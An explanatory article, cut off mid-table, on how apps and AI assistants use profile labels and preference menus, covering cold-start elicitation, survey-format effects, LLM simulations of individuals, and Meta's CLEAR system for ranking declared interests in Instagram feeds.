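# Profile Labels and Preference Menus as Goals for Recommenders and Personal Agents

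## What profile labels are and why products ask for them

A profile label is a short category that a product attaches to a user, such as "fitness" or "budget traveller". Users often pick their own labels. Many apps ask new users to complete an onboarding survey before first use, choosing each answer from a menu, or fixed set of options. The product stores the answers in a profile, together with settings and any preferences the user has written out, and uses the profile to choose which posts to show, how to phrase a reply or which workout to schedule. Companies also assign labels based on what people click and watch. Social media feeds and AI assistants use both kinds of label, as do automated investment services, which choose a portfolio based on a user's questionnaire answers.

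Suppose Ruth downloads a health app. The first screen lists six goals to choose from: Lose weight, Build muscle, Get fit, Sleep better, Eat well, Reduce stress. She taps "Get fit". She wants to get fit for a walking holiday with her sister in September, because last year she had to stop halfway up every hill. She has a bad knee, she hates gyms, and her only free time is before work. She would also like to sleep better, but the screen allows only one answer.

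The software now has a record that one morning Ruth preferred one phrase to five others. The record doesn't include the hills, the knee, what she would give up to get fit, or when she would consider the goal met. The software will still act on her tap, so somebody has to decide what "Get fit" means in terms of exercises and schedules. Somebody at the company made that decision for Ruth, probably long before she downloaded the app.

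### Four kinds of label

Real goal menus look a lot like Ruth's. Centr's *How do I set up my profile and goals?*, a help page for a fitness app, lists seven goals, of which "Stay Healthy & Fit" is closest to hers. The user's goal shapes both workouts and meals, but the seven goals share only three meal plans. Choosing "Stay Healthy & Fit" over "Get Toned", "Increase Cardio Endurance" or "Everyday Strength & Mobility" doesn't change the meal plan.

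Fitbod, another training app, also offers seven goals and publishes the exercises, repetitions, rest between sets and amount of cardio that each one sets. "Get Stronger" means four to six repetitions with heavy weights. "Build Muscle" means eight to twelve with moderate weights and rests of 30 to 60 seconds. Each goal is the name of a bundle of settings, and Fitbod's advice treats it that way. The company suggests "Reduce Bodyweight" for the stamina that soccer and basketball demand. It has no option for people who want to lose fat while gaining muscle, so it sends them to "Improve Fitness" or "Get Stronger". This is sensible advice for getting the right workout, but it means that a profile marked "Reduce Bodyweight" may belong to a thin soccer player who doesn't want to lose weight. Fitbod does not adjust the goal as the user progresses, so the label stays until the user changes it.

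The same label can also cover different sets of goals. Fitbod describes "Improve Fitness" as balanced training for strength, endurance and overall health. Tonal, which makes a home gym, describes its own "Improve Fitness" as functional strength, balance and flexibility. *Get Smarter Workout Recommendations With More Specific Training Goals*, an undated article Rao wrote for Tonal, quotes the company's director of applied training science, John Christie, as saying the phrase "can be interpreted in so many ways". Tonal therefore added a second layer of questions about the results a member cares about most. One of the new answers, "Consistency", had no effect on the recommended workouts when Rao wrote. It indicated to Tonal that the member might like some features the company was still building.

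Interest tags in a feed work on a smaller scale, one topic at a time. In October 2026 the newsletter platform Substack added a page of content preferences, which Substack's *You told us you wanted more control over your feed* (2026) describes as a set of dials. Readers can adjust the topics they follow, mute keywords, and ask for more or less video, audio, longform writing or community chatter. Meta's *User Control* lists a similar tool, "Your Algorithm", where people name topics they want to see more or less of. With such menus, people can only ask for what the designers included. When "Your Algorithm" reached Instagram's main feed in June 2026, it had no way to ask for more posts from accounts one already follows, an omission criticized in the headline of Bell's *You Can Personalize Your Instagram Algorithm Now* (2026). Meta does offer a separate feed of favourite accounts.

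Chatbots let users choose a conversational style from a menu. OpenAI gives ChatGPT users a dropdown called "Base style and tone", with a default and six personalities: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes more controls for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji, which users can each set to More, Default or Less. A personality doesn't change what the chatbot can do or its safety rules, and a user who has chosen Friendly still gets ordinary code when asking for a program to calculate shipping costs.

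Of these labels, the emoji setting is probably the closest to what the person wants. Someone who asks for fewer emoji wants exactly that, and can see in the next reply whether the setting worked. Ruth will have to wait until September to find out. A one-word personality is a less exact match. OpenAI's "Friendly" also tends to point out trade-offs and occasionally ask clarifying questions, which might annoy someone who only wanted a warmer voice.

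A personal agent, software that takes actions such as booking, buying or filtering for one user, may keep its labels in a text file. The agent software OpenClaw loads one such file, USER.md, at the start of each session. According to OpenClaw's *User model*, the file holds stable preferences, communication style, relationships and current projects in at most 4,000 characters. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *USER template* had blanks for name, pronouns and timezone, and prompts about what the person cares about and what annoys them. OpenClaw now uses dated entries, each a single instruction beginning with a word like Always, Never or Prefer.

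Changing a description into an instruction matters more than it looks. If the profile includes "Ruth has a bad knee", the agent has to work out what that means for each booking. The instruction "Never book a hotel without a lift" gives the right result on most trips, but it also rules out a hotel without a lift when the only good room available is on its ground floor.

A profile file can still be filled in from a menu, even though it has space for whole sentences. *Onboard*, a setup script for an agent called dorabot, has the agent interview a new user and write up the answers as a USER.md file. Every question comes with three or four options to click, on the grounds that clicking is "faster and more engaging than typing". The example question about tone offers Casual, Direct, Professional and Blunt. The options come first, but users can always pick "Other" and type something, and the agent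 shows them the finished file so that they can correct it.

### Cold start, and why the surveys are short

Companies ask for profile labels because they have little else to go on when a user first arrives. Cold start is the period in which a system has no record of a new user's behaviour. It is especially difficult for collaborative filtering, the family of methods that recommends things to a person based on what similar people liked, because the system has no basis for finding similar people. *Pairwise and Attribute-Aware Decision Tree-Based Preference Elicitation for Cold-Start Recommendation* (2025) explains that such a system cannot reliably model someone who has no history. One remedy is elicitation, which covers any procedure for finding out what people prefer. The simplest version is to show newcomers some items or topics and ask which they like.

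Assistants face the cold-start problem too. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, imagine two people who ask for the best treatment for lower back pain. One is a physical therapist who wants anatomical detail and clinical protocols, and the other is a patient with no medical background who wants simple steps in plain language. The best answer for either would hinder the other, and neither is likely to explain what they need unless asked. Bose and colleagues add that cold start recurs, even for people with a long history, whenever a new task depends on preferences that earlier tasks did not involve, so an assistant that has planned Ruth's dinners for a year may still have no information about her knee.

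So there is a lot to ask, and designers have good reasons to ask very little of it. Microsoft, in its guidance for people who design AI products, treats elicitation as a fallback for when other ways around cold start have failed. It advises designers to:

- collect only the minimum they need to create a meaningful experience;
- make the session optional if they can;
- let people carry on without finishing it.

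Microsoft's reasons are that questions are cumbersome and distract people from what they came to do, and that users may worry about privacy or not see what they get in return for personal information.

Companies also use profile labels to keep people from giving up and leaving during onboarding. Gravatar's *Personalized recommendations from the first click* warns that every onboarding step risks "drop-off", but it gives no figures. Gravatar has an interest in the claim because it offers apps a way to skip the survey and fetch the interests a person has already listed on a Gravatar profile. Its own example shows a problem with this approach. The tag "software engineer" might translate into technology and startups in a podcast app, and into hoodies, sneakers and minimalist bags in a fashion store. Since the engineer never mentioned clothes, someone at the store would have to guess, and the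 guess would apply to every engineer who arrived with the tag.

This explains why labels contain so little information. Microsoft's advice seems right for making a first session feel worthwhile without tiring users. But planning Ruth's exercise through the summer takes much more information than a decent first session does, and a product can easily keep using her first answer for both. Microsoft does suggest letting people express more preferences if they wish, and conversation now makes that easier. Google's Health Coach, which became available globally in May 2026, opens with a conversation instead of a bare list. Users can bring up their goals, daily routine, equipment and injuries, so Ruth could at least mention her knee.

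### How software acts on a label

A recommender, the software that chooses what goes into a feed or a list of suggestions, typically works in two stages. Retrieval picks a manageable set of candidates from everything available, and ranking scores and sorts them. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind Instagram's topic controls and points out that retrieval determines which items can be ranked. If the catalogue contains one gentle programme for hill walkers and retrieval misses it, Ruth won't see it, however good the ranking is.

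A label can enter at either stage. In Substack's *Demystifying the feed*, the company's head of machine learning, Mike Cohen, explains that the software turns information about a reader, including location, language, subscriptions, follows and chosen interests, into a numerical representation that it can compare with possible posts. If s(u, i) is the score of item i for user u, ticking "poetry" changes u, the description of the reader, but not s, the rule the company chooses for what counts as a good match.

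A system's target is the quantity it tries to maximize. Cohen says Substack's feed should get people to discover publications, subscribe and ideally pay. Substack also writes that it wants to lead readers to work they'll care about. Nobody can measure caring directly, so subscriptions serve as a proxy, a measurable stand-in. As evidence that the feed is succeeding, Substack reported in October 2026 that its app had driven nearly 800,000 paid subscriptions and more than 80 million free ones in six months. Paying for a newsletter is surely better evidence of caring than scrolling past it, but these figures are counts of sign-ups, and people can sign up for a newsletter and never open it again.

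Fitbod's label has more influence because it selects the settings the software uses to build workouts. In practice, the company's definition of "Improve Fitness" becomes the software's goal.

An assistant built on a language model usually takes in a profile as text. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* explains that, at the start of a session, the Hermes Agent software copies the user's profile into the system prompt, the text the model receives before the conversation. The model then generates its replies from that text and what the user types. Lines in the profile don't have fixed weights the way inputs to a ranking score might. How much a line such as "prefers concise answers" affects the replies depends on the model's training and the rest of the prompt. OpenAI warns, for example, that a saved memory that the user likes serious, professional replies may mute or override the personality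 the user picked from the dropdown.

### What the person wants

Economists and recommender designers distinguish a stated preference, what a person says they want, from a revealed preference, what their choices suggest they want. Ruth's stated preference is "Get fit." If she finishes every stretching session over the next month and abandons every session of jumping and sprinting, her revealed preference, based on the app's records, is for stretching.

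Ruth's intent here means what she wants from the system in the situation at hand, including the limits and trade-offs she hasn't stated. She wants to get up the hills. She quits the jumping because it hurts her knee, and she would happily do something just as hard on a bicycle if the app offered it. Her tap and her behaviour are both evidence of her intent, but they are easy to misread because the tap depended on which six goals were on the screen and the behaviour depended on which workouts the app offered her.

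Researchers have found such gaps in news feeds. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of personalised news recommenders, calls readers' stated interests "informative but incomplete" as a guide to what they click. Young adults in the study *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) suspected that platforms stick with engagement measures because these suit the business, and doubted that the measures reflect what users value. These opinions don't prove the platforms' motives, but they are a reason not to assume that behaviour shows people's preferences more accurately than survey answers do.

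How close does software come to what a person wants when it optimises for a label? For Ruth, the test is whether she gets up the hills in September without stopping. The app records only whether she finished her workouts, and it has to learn from that unless she comes back and tells it about the hills.

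## How much a choice from a menu can say

A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The maximum is 3 bits for eight options and about 2.6 for the six in Ruth's app. A tap carries the maximum only if all the options are equally popular. In general, the average is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits, where pᵢ is the share of users who pick option i. If half of all users tap "Lose weight" and the rest divide evenly among the other five goals, a tap carries about 2.2 bits on average.

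Three bits, enough to pick one of eight labels, can be plenty. Suppose the app only needs to know how hard Ruth's workouts should be, and that people's ideal intensities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With no information, the app's best guess for everyone is 0.5, which gives a mean squared error of 1/12, or 0.083. Now suppose it offers k labels, each covering an equal slice of the range, and gives everyone in a slice a workout at the midpoint. Nobody's workout is more than 1/(2k) from their ideal, and the mean squared error falls to 1/(12k²). Four labels cut the error by 94%, to 0.005. Eight cut it to 0.001, so there is little reason to offer more than four. ChatGPT's emoji setting has three positions, which is probably enough.

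But the app also has to set joint strain, time of day, session length, indoors or outdoors, company, equipment, variety, pace of progress and how often to send reminders, which makes ten preferences in all. If each has four levels and they are independent, there are 4¹⁰ possible profiles, or about a million, and identifying one takes 20 bits. A menu of eight labels could split three of the ten preferences into high and low and ignore the other seven. The error averaged over all ten would fall only from 0.083 to 0.065. Ten separate questions with four options each would reduce it to 0.005. Multiple choice works well enough for one preference at a time, but fails when a single phrase like "Get fit" has to cover a combination.

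Real preferences aren't independent, so a label can cover several that tend to go together. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) gives an idea of how much this helps, using European Social Survey answers to 15 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration, religion and climate. Its measure of effective dimensions was nearly ten, on a scale where 15 would mean the answers were unrelated and 1 would mean they all moved together. Workout preferences may be more closely related than political ones, but a designer would have to check.

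### Differences between people with the same label

Let X be how much of something a person wants, and L the person's label. The variation in X splits into two parts:

Var(X) = Var(E[X | L]) + E[Var(X | L)]

The first part is the difference between the labels' averages. The second is the difference among people who share a label, which a product can't address if it treats them all alike. With the four intensity labels above, the first part is 94% of the total. For joint strain, the goal menu might do no better than chance, since people with bad knees could choose any of the six goals.

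Suchecki and Florès measured this split using profiles of 31 attributes, including country, age, health, feelings about income and 21 personal values. Across 14,000 people, the profiles explained 19% of the variation in answers. The other 81% was among people whom the profiles could not tell apart. Some of that remainder is noise, because people don't give the same answers every time. But even if half of all the variation were noise, the profiles would explain only about 38% of the other half. The method adds up the effects of separate attributes, so it may also miss some effects of combinations.

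Suchecki and Florès then gave the same profiles to two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, and had them answer as the person described. The profile produced 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in the real people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average for people with that profile, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answers. An assistant that finds "budget traveller" in a profile might likewise assume that its user fits the label more closely than most budget travellers do.

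To book a trip, the assistant also needs information that the label leaves out. Suppose it finds a direct flight for €140 and one for €60 that takes seven hours longer. The cheaper flight is better only if the traveller values an hour at less than about €11, and the label "budget traveller" doesn't include that figure. It also doesn't show how strongly she cares about saving, since she may enjoy a bargain or may have no money. She may refuse to share a bathroom however much it saves, or travel cheaply alone but not with her elderly father. The label may also be out of date if she picked it as a student and has since got a job.

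### How the menu changes the answer

The calculations so far assume that people know what they want and pick the nearest option, but survey researchers have good evidence that the list itself affects the answer. After the 2008 US presidential election, pollsters asked voters which issue had mattered most to their choice. Of those given a list of five issues, 58% chose the economy, compared with 35% of those who answered in their own words. The first group could also volunteer an issue that wasn't on the list, so an "Other" button, like the one in dorabot's setup interview, probably doesn't remove the listed options' influence.

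Many interest menus ask people to tick everything that applies. In *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*, Lau and Kennedy (2019) compared this format with a separate yes-or-no question for each item. They randomly assigned 4,581 US adults to one of the two formats and asked about unpleasant experiences, such as losing a home to foreclosure. For all twelve items, a larger share of people reported the experience when asked yes-or-no questions, by 8 percentage points on average. Lau and Kennedy considered the higher figures more accurate, since people are more likely to hide such experiences than to invent them.

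Self-descriptions, which are closer to what a profile holds, can shift much further. In an earlier experiment that Lau and Kennedy also report, 44% of people ticked "honor and duty are my core values" on a list, while 78% said yes to it as a separate question. It is harder to know which figure to believe here, because some people will agree with almost any flattering statement. Callegaro, Murakami and colleagues (2015), in *Yes–no answers versus check-all in self-administered modes*, pooled the research on the two formats and found that 1.42 times as many people endorse an item when it is a yes-or-no question. They judged the few studies that checked answers against the truth to be inconclusive. *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items* reports no difference when both formats appear as grids, and a higher selection rate only when the yes-or-no questions appear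 one at a time.

An empty box is therefore weak evidence that someone isn't interested. If 30% of new readers tick "poetry" and the factor of 1.42 applies, about 43% would say yes if the app asked them directly. The additional readers are nearly one in five of those who left the box empty. Callegaro and colleagues also found that items rank in the same order of popularity in both formats, so a company can learn from tick boxes which topics its readers like most and still be wrong about many individual readers.

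The order of the options usually matters less. Its average effect across 40 tick-all questions in the Pew Research Center's archive was 3 points. The effect was larger in the tick-all version of the same list of personal traits, where 57% of people chose whichever trait came first and 42% chose whichever came last. A list of political traits in the same survey showed almost no such effect.

Defaults can have a large effect even when they are easy to change. In an online experiment published in 2003, the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate. When they were donors unless they opted out, 82% remained donors. With no default, 79% chose to donate. A profile with "Default" in the style field could belong to someone who tried all the personalities and liked that one best, or to someone who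 never opened the menu.

One explanation for why the format of a question matters so much is that people skim, and stop once they have given an acceptable answer. Another is that people often don't have a preference until somebody asks, and put one together from whatever the question brings to mind. Psychologists call these constructed preferences.

In a classic 1971 experiment, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered students pairs of bets with about the same expected value. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4, and the long shot had a one-in-three chance of winning $16, with small losses otherwise. Many students chose the safe bet but, when asked to price each bet, priced the long shot higher. Of the 173 students, 127 did this every time they had chosen a safe bet. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding,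 using real money and tighter controls, but got the same reversals. People seem to focus on the chance of winning when they choose a bet and on the size of the prize when they price one. Slovic argued in a 1995 article, "The Construction of Preference", that asking people for a preference often helps to create it.

Related effects still appear in large samples. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, repeated 16 well-known experiments on judgment and choice with 2,058 US adults and reproduced nearly all the published results. The reproduced results included the effects of describing the same outcomes as gains or losses, and of mentioning a high or low number before asking for an estimate.

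Some preferences do exist before anyone asks about them. Ruth hates gyms however anyone phrases the question. But she may have had no view on "Get fit" versus "Build muscle" until the two appeared on her screen.

### Short descriptions against long ones

If a label contains so little information, a longer description should do better. Researchers can now test this by giving a language model a short or long description of a real person and comparing its predictions with that person's actual answers. The short descriptions in these tests are mostly demographic facts such as age, gender and education, so they are only a rough stand-in for labels like "fitness" or "budget traveller".

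In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. Participants also wrote a paragraph about themselves, answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), took a personality test and played economic games for real money. The model, Claude Opus 5.5, then predicted answers the researchers had withheld from it.

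| What the model knew | Survey answers correct | Personality traits, correlation | Economic games, average error (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| *The person's own answers two weeks later* | *79.5%* | *0.95* | *0.21* |

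Giving everyone the most common answer scores 59.3% on the survey, so demographics added about one point. The paragraph people wrote about themselves added less than half a point, so a free-text box may not fix the problem on its own. The interview added ten points. Most of that gain didn't require the full two hours, since accuracy was still 67.1% after Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript.

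To test whether the model was just bad at using demographics, Park and colleagues trained a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions. It reached 62.2% with demographics and 75.2% with interviews and surveys, so the short description seems to lack information that the interviews and surveys contain.

But two-hour interviews about people's lives didn't help predict their choices in the games, such as how much money to share with a stranger. Guessing the average for everyone gives an error of 0.28, and predictions from every description had errors within about 0.01 of that. Predictions from interviews and surveys also correlated less with people's choices (0.45 to 0.50) than predictions from demographics did (0.56).

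Toubia and colleagues built similar simulations, called digital twins, from each person's answers to about 500 questions, which took more than two hours. The twins were about 72% accurate on questions left out of the description, while people's consistency with their own earlier answers was 82%. These figures don't show how well a shorter description would have done. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* by inviting the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a model that knew nothing about the person scored 0.734, a list of 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and the full record scored 0.748. The difference between the last two could easily be chance.

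The full record did help the model tell people apart. The correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.197 with the full record and 0.145 with demographics. Peng and colleagues explain the discrepancy with an example of two people who rate themselves 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographics might lead the model to predict 3 for both, and the full record might lead it to predict 3 and 5. Both sets of predictions are off by one point per person, but the second ranks the two people correctly. The correct ranking helps an app decide which of two users should see the harder workout, but it is less useful to Ruth if the app sets every workout slightly too hard. Conversely, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that a model can achieve a low average error by staying close to the population average, without predicting individuals at all.

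Long descriptions may have helped much more in Park's project than in Peng's because Park's interviews and survey questions both covered family, work and politics, even after the researchers removed close overlaps. Peng's studies asked about new subjects, such as algorithms that screen job applicants. Park's results for the economic games fit this explanation. The projects also used different models, but that is a less likely explanation, because Peng and colleagues tried several newer models and the best correlation they got from any setup was 0.232.

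In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), Wang, Hunt and colleagues used the same LLM digital twins to rebuild 12 behavioural studies. The twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which people differed from the average. The researchers then added a study of how members of one US party think the other party sees them, where a person's own party should matter a great deal. Even there, richer descriptions of people did not reliably reduce the number of human answers researchers would need. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), removing demographics and personality traits from the description had no consistent effect on how well models simulated people changing their minds.

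More detail did improve accuracy in a German study. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) used a national household panel that was not designed for simulating people. For 500 people, Kinzinger and Hartmann started with 38 basic facts and added up to 728 other answers. Accuracy rose by 5.2 percentage points on average and the correlation by about 0.22. They added the questions with the highest entropy first, using the formula for bits given above, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The first quarter of the added answers did not improve accuracy, and adding questions in random order worked just as well. A question can divide the population evenly, and so carry many bits, without those bits being relevant to the software's task.

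The best evidence for short labels comes from Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. They had a language model read some of a person's past ratings, of toxic language or political statements for example, and write a short description of the values behind them. A second model used the description to predict the person's other ratings. The usable information in a description is the drop in prediction error it brings:

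I = H(rating | item) − H(rating | item, description)

Here H is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual rating. On the four large datasets, the written profiles kept more than 70% of the usable information in the ratings. Demographics generally added little, except in a US opinion survey, where they included political affiliation and beat the written profiles.

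Sorensen and colleagues then replaced the individual profiles with a few shared ones. For political opinions and the toxicity of chatbot conversations, eight shared profiles predicted ratings about as well as individual profiles did, and even two kept more than half of the usable information. For toxicity, the two groups differed roughly in whether they had a high tolerance for offensive language. Shared profiles kept much less of the information on the other two large datasets, which covered hate speech and moral judgments.

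So 3 bits can be nearly enough when people differ in only a few ways that matter for the task. But these eight labels had an advantage over the ones on Ruth's screen. Sorensen and colleagues chose the set that best predicted people's ratings, and the software used each person's past ratings to place them in a group, so nobody had to choose a two-word phrase to describe themselves.

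## From a chosen interest to a ranked feed

A feed that lets users type in a new interest may have no past behaviour to check that interest against, so it has to rely on what they typed, at least at first.

Suppose Ruth opens "Your Algorithm" on Instagram and adds "hill walking". She has hardly ever watched a video about it, so the ranking models have no basis for predicting that she would enjoy one. Guo and colleagues describe the several steps that CLEAR, the Meta system behind "Your Algorithm", takes to get such a video to the top of her feed. Parts of CLEAR have run for more than a year, and it now serves four places on Instagram and Facebook. It adds a list of interests that people can read and edit, along with software that acts on the list, and leaves the existing ranking models unchanged.

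### Two kinds of interest on one list

Ruth's list starts with interests the system has inferred from her behaviour. A language model reads a condensed version of her recent activity and proposes phrases such as "sourdough baking". The software then searches her history for events that support each phrase, such as videos she watched, and drops any phrase with fewer than three. This makes the list more precise but shorter. When Meta raised the minimum from zero events to three, the share of interests that matched a reference profile rose from 69.9% to 77.4%, but the share of the reference profile that the list covered fell from 46.2% to 28.7%.

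"Hill walking" is a declared interest, meaning that the user chose or typed it. It skips this check because a new hobby may not appear in Ruth's history. It still has to pass the same content rules as an inferred interest, and Ruth sees an error message if it fails. The software also normalises her text, converting it to a standard form so that every later step refers to the same interest. Ruth can check how Instagram has interpreted an interest by tapping it to see examples of the videos it covers, as Social Media Today reported.

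CLEAR stores declared interests separately from inferred ones and gives the declared ones precedence. An inferred interest may expire when the related activity declines, but "hill walking" stays until Ruth removes it. If she deletes "sourdough baking", the language model can't add it back when updating her profile. This precedence applies only to what is on the list, so hill-walking videos don't necessarily outrank everything else.

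Meta had 393 users rate 7,261 of the interests it displayed to them. They judged about 88.5% accurate, and most often rejected one because they had watched the content without being interested in it. These ratings can't show which interests are missing. In a separate test, Meta compared the first ten interests from its generator with lists that users had confirmed and added to. About 81% of the ten were right, but they covered only 29% of the users' lists. Ten phrases can't cover a long list, but the low coverage is still a good reason to let people add their own interests.

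### From two words to a video

The feed now needs some hill-walking videos to choose from, and CLEAR looks for them in four ways:

- It runs a text search for "hill walking" and for rewordings suited to Ruth's profile.
- It turns the phrase into a numerical representation and fetches videos with similar ones.
- It starts from anything relevant that Ruth has already watched and looks for videos with a similar audience.
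- It uses a generative model to find more candidates.

The first two methods supply most of the early candidates for a new interest. CLEAR can prepare candidates for older interests in advance, but it fetches candidates for a new interest when the user next requests a feed.

A small model then scores how well each video matches the topic, and CLEAR removes those that score too low. The same model checks videos that the ordinary recommender found, so a hill-walking video counts as one whichever system found it. The score measures only the fit to the topic, so a video about hiking thirty miles a day over rough ground matches "hill walking" even though it is no use to someone with a bad knee.

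The matching videos join the ordinary pool of candidates, where most would be outranked because the ranking models have little evidence that Ruth likes hills. CLEAR therefore temporarily raises their scores at both an early and a late stage of ranking. It can also reserve a few of the top positions for videos that match a recent request, whatever their scores.

Facebook's version of Your Algorithm, which Meta announced in October 2026, works in a similar way. A newly added interest gets extra weight for a limited period, according to a post from Meta's engineers that Hutchinson (2026) summarises in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*. Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, adds that recommendations can change within the same session, and that Meta combines what people ask for with the signals it already uses.

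### A worked example

Guo and colleagues don't give the size of the temporary term or how long it lasts, so the formula and numbers below are only an illustration. Let the score of video i for user u, t days after she adds an interest, be

S(u, i, t) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ(u, i) + b · m(i) · 2^(−t/h)

The first term is a weighted sum of predicted reactions. Each pₖ is the predicted probability of one reaction, such as watching to the end or tapping "like", and wₖ is the weight the company gives that reaction. The second term is the boost for a requested topic. The match m runs from 0 for an off-topic video to 1 for a perfect match, b is the size of the boost on the first day, and h is the number of days the boost takes to halve.

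Suppose the company gives watching to the end a weight of 0.6 and liking a weight of 0.4. A cookery video and a hill-walking video are candidates for Ruth's feed. The models predict an 80% chance that she watches the cookery video to the end and a 30% chance that she likes it, so it scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. For the hill-walking video, the chances are 60% and 35%, so it scores 0.50. Without a boost, Ruth sees the cookery video first.

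Now add a boost of 0.20 that halves every seven days.

| Days since Ruth added "hill walking" | Boost | Hill-walking video | Cookery video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 14 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 28 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

Hill walking leads for a week, and after that Ruth's predicted reactions decide the order. In general, the lead lasts h · log₂(b/g) days, where b is the initial boost, h is its half-life in days, and g is the gap between the two videos' scores before the boost. With a gap of 0.05, the requested topic leads for two weeks, and with a gap of 0.20 or more, it never leads. Doubling the boost adds only one week.

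The predictions can also change while the boost is running. If Ruth watches the first few hill-walking videos to the end, the models will predict better reactions to the next ones, and once the prediction passes 0.60 the topic no longer needs a boost. If she skips them and the prediction quickly drops to 0.45, cookery overtakes after about three days instead of seven.

### Keeping one topic from taking over

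If every matching video got the full boost, Ruth might open Instagram and see only videos of hills. CLEAR therefore counts the videos she has recently seen on each interest, including those from the ordinary recommender. The count fades over time, and CLEAR promotes a topic less while its count is high.

Suppose each hill-walking video Ruth has just seen lowers the score of the next one by 0.04. On the first day, the first three score 0.70, 0.66 and 0.62, all ahead of the cookery video. The fourth scores 0.58, so the cookery video is shown next. If the count of recently seen hill-walking videos halves overnight, the next morning's penalty is 0.06 and the boost is 0.18, so hill walking ranks first again at 0.62.

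In a six-day experiment with randomly assigned users, Meta compared its real-time count with an older version that updated once a day. The real-time count and recalibrated limits together lowered Meta's measure of days with flooding by 15.4%.

A recommender can also stop acting on a chosen interest. Under an earlier policy, CLEAR stopped fetching special candidates for an interest once that interest reached a fixed age. The newer policy reserves some capacity for the latest requests and gives the rest to the interests that people have gone longest without seeing, although older interests qualify only if they have enough recent views. In a week-long randomised comparison, the share of active interests for which people watched a matching video for at least three seconds was 8.34% higher under the newer policy, and the number of days on which people saw something they had asked for was 2.43%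 higher. Both figures are relative, so a share of 50% would have become about 54%. Three seconds of watching is weak evidence of interest, but the comparison suggests that the old age limit was cutting off topics that people would still stop to look at.

### How often a request has an effect

On the day that people added new interests on Instagram, the average user received at least one matching video for 79.6% of those interests. This figure covers only users who went on to watch more than ten videos that day. One matching video is enough for an interest to count, even if the user watched 200 videos.

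Meta also found that videos matching a declared interest made up at least 5% of recommendations for 82.6% of eligible users who had declared one. Some of these videos would have been recommended anyway, because CLEAR also counts matches that the ordinary recommender found.

Both figures depend on how CLEAR itself classifies matches. Meta had a separate AI model analyze a sample of the videos and compare them with the interests they were supposed to serve. It classified 87.2% of showings as on topic. Versions of this model had agreed with human labels 93% to 98% of the time on a test set of 137 pairs, which deliberately included a large share of hard cases. Since about one in eight of the supposed matches was off topic, the true same-day figure is probably somewhat below 79.6%.

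To test how much of this is due to the request, Guo and colleagues randomly assigned users to the full system or one of four reduced versions, each with one more layer switched off than the last. They measured how often a newly declared interest received a matching video on the same day.

| Layer switched off, in order | Further loss (percentage points) | Total loss so far |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary ranking boosts | 8.7 | 8.7 |
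| Reserved top positions | 11.1 | 19.8 |
| Filters for unwanted content | No measurable change | 19.8 |
| Special fetching of candidates | 13.7 | 33.5 |

The full set of layers therefore adds 33.5 points. Guo and colleagues call the success rate without any of the layers substantial but don't report it. If the full system did about as well in the experiment as the 79.6% measured in production, the rate without the layers would be around 46%. This estimate is rough because the experiment used a slightly narrower definition of success, but it suggests that more than half of the successes would have happened even if Instagram had ignored the request. The likely reasons are that many people ask for topics they already watch and that popular topics turn up in most feeds sooner or later.

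The loss measured for each layer depends on the order in which Meta removed them. When Meta removed the boosts, the reserved positions still brought some matching videos to the top, which probably reduced the loss. Meta removed special fetching last, when there were no boosts or reserved positions left to promote the videos it fetched. Removing it first might well have caused a loss larger than 13.7 points, because the other layers would have had fewer matching videos to promote.

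Meta also measured how often a match appeared within the first 16 videos. By this measure, the boosts, reserved positions and special fetching each accounted for 12 to 13 points. The boosts matter more here than over a whole day, probably because the ordinary recommender has fewer chances to show a hill-walking video by itself.

### How people react to what they asked for

Showing Ruth a hill-walking video is useful only if she wants to watch it. Guo and colleagues studied people with at least one declared interest on Reels, Instagram's short-video feed, and compared their reactions to matching videos with their reactions to their other recommendations. The results were mixed.

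| Reaction | Matching a declared interest | Other recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Share liked | 11.55% | 9.90% |
| Positive taps on content controls for each negative tap | 6.44 | 2.95 |
| Skipped within three seconds | 1.6 percentage points more | — |
| Time spent per showing | 10% less | — |

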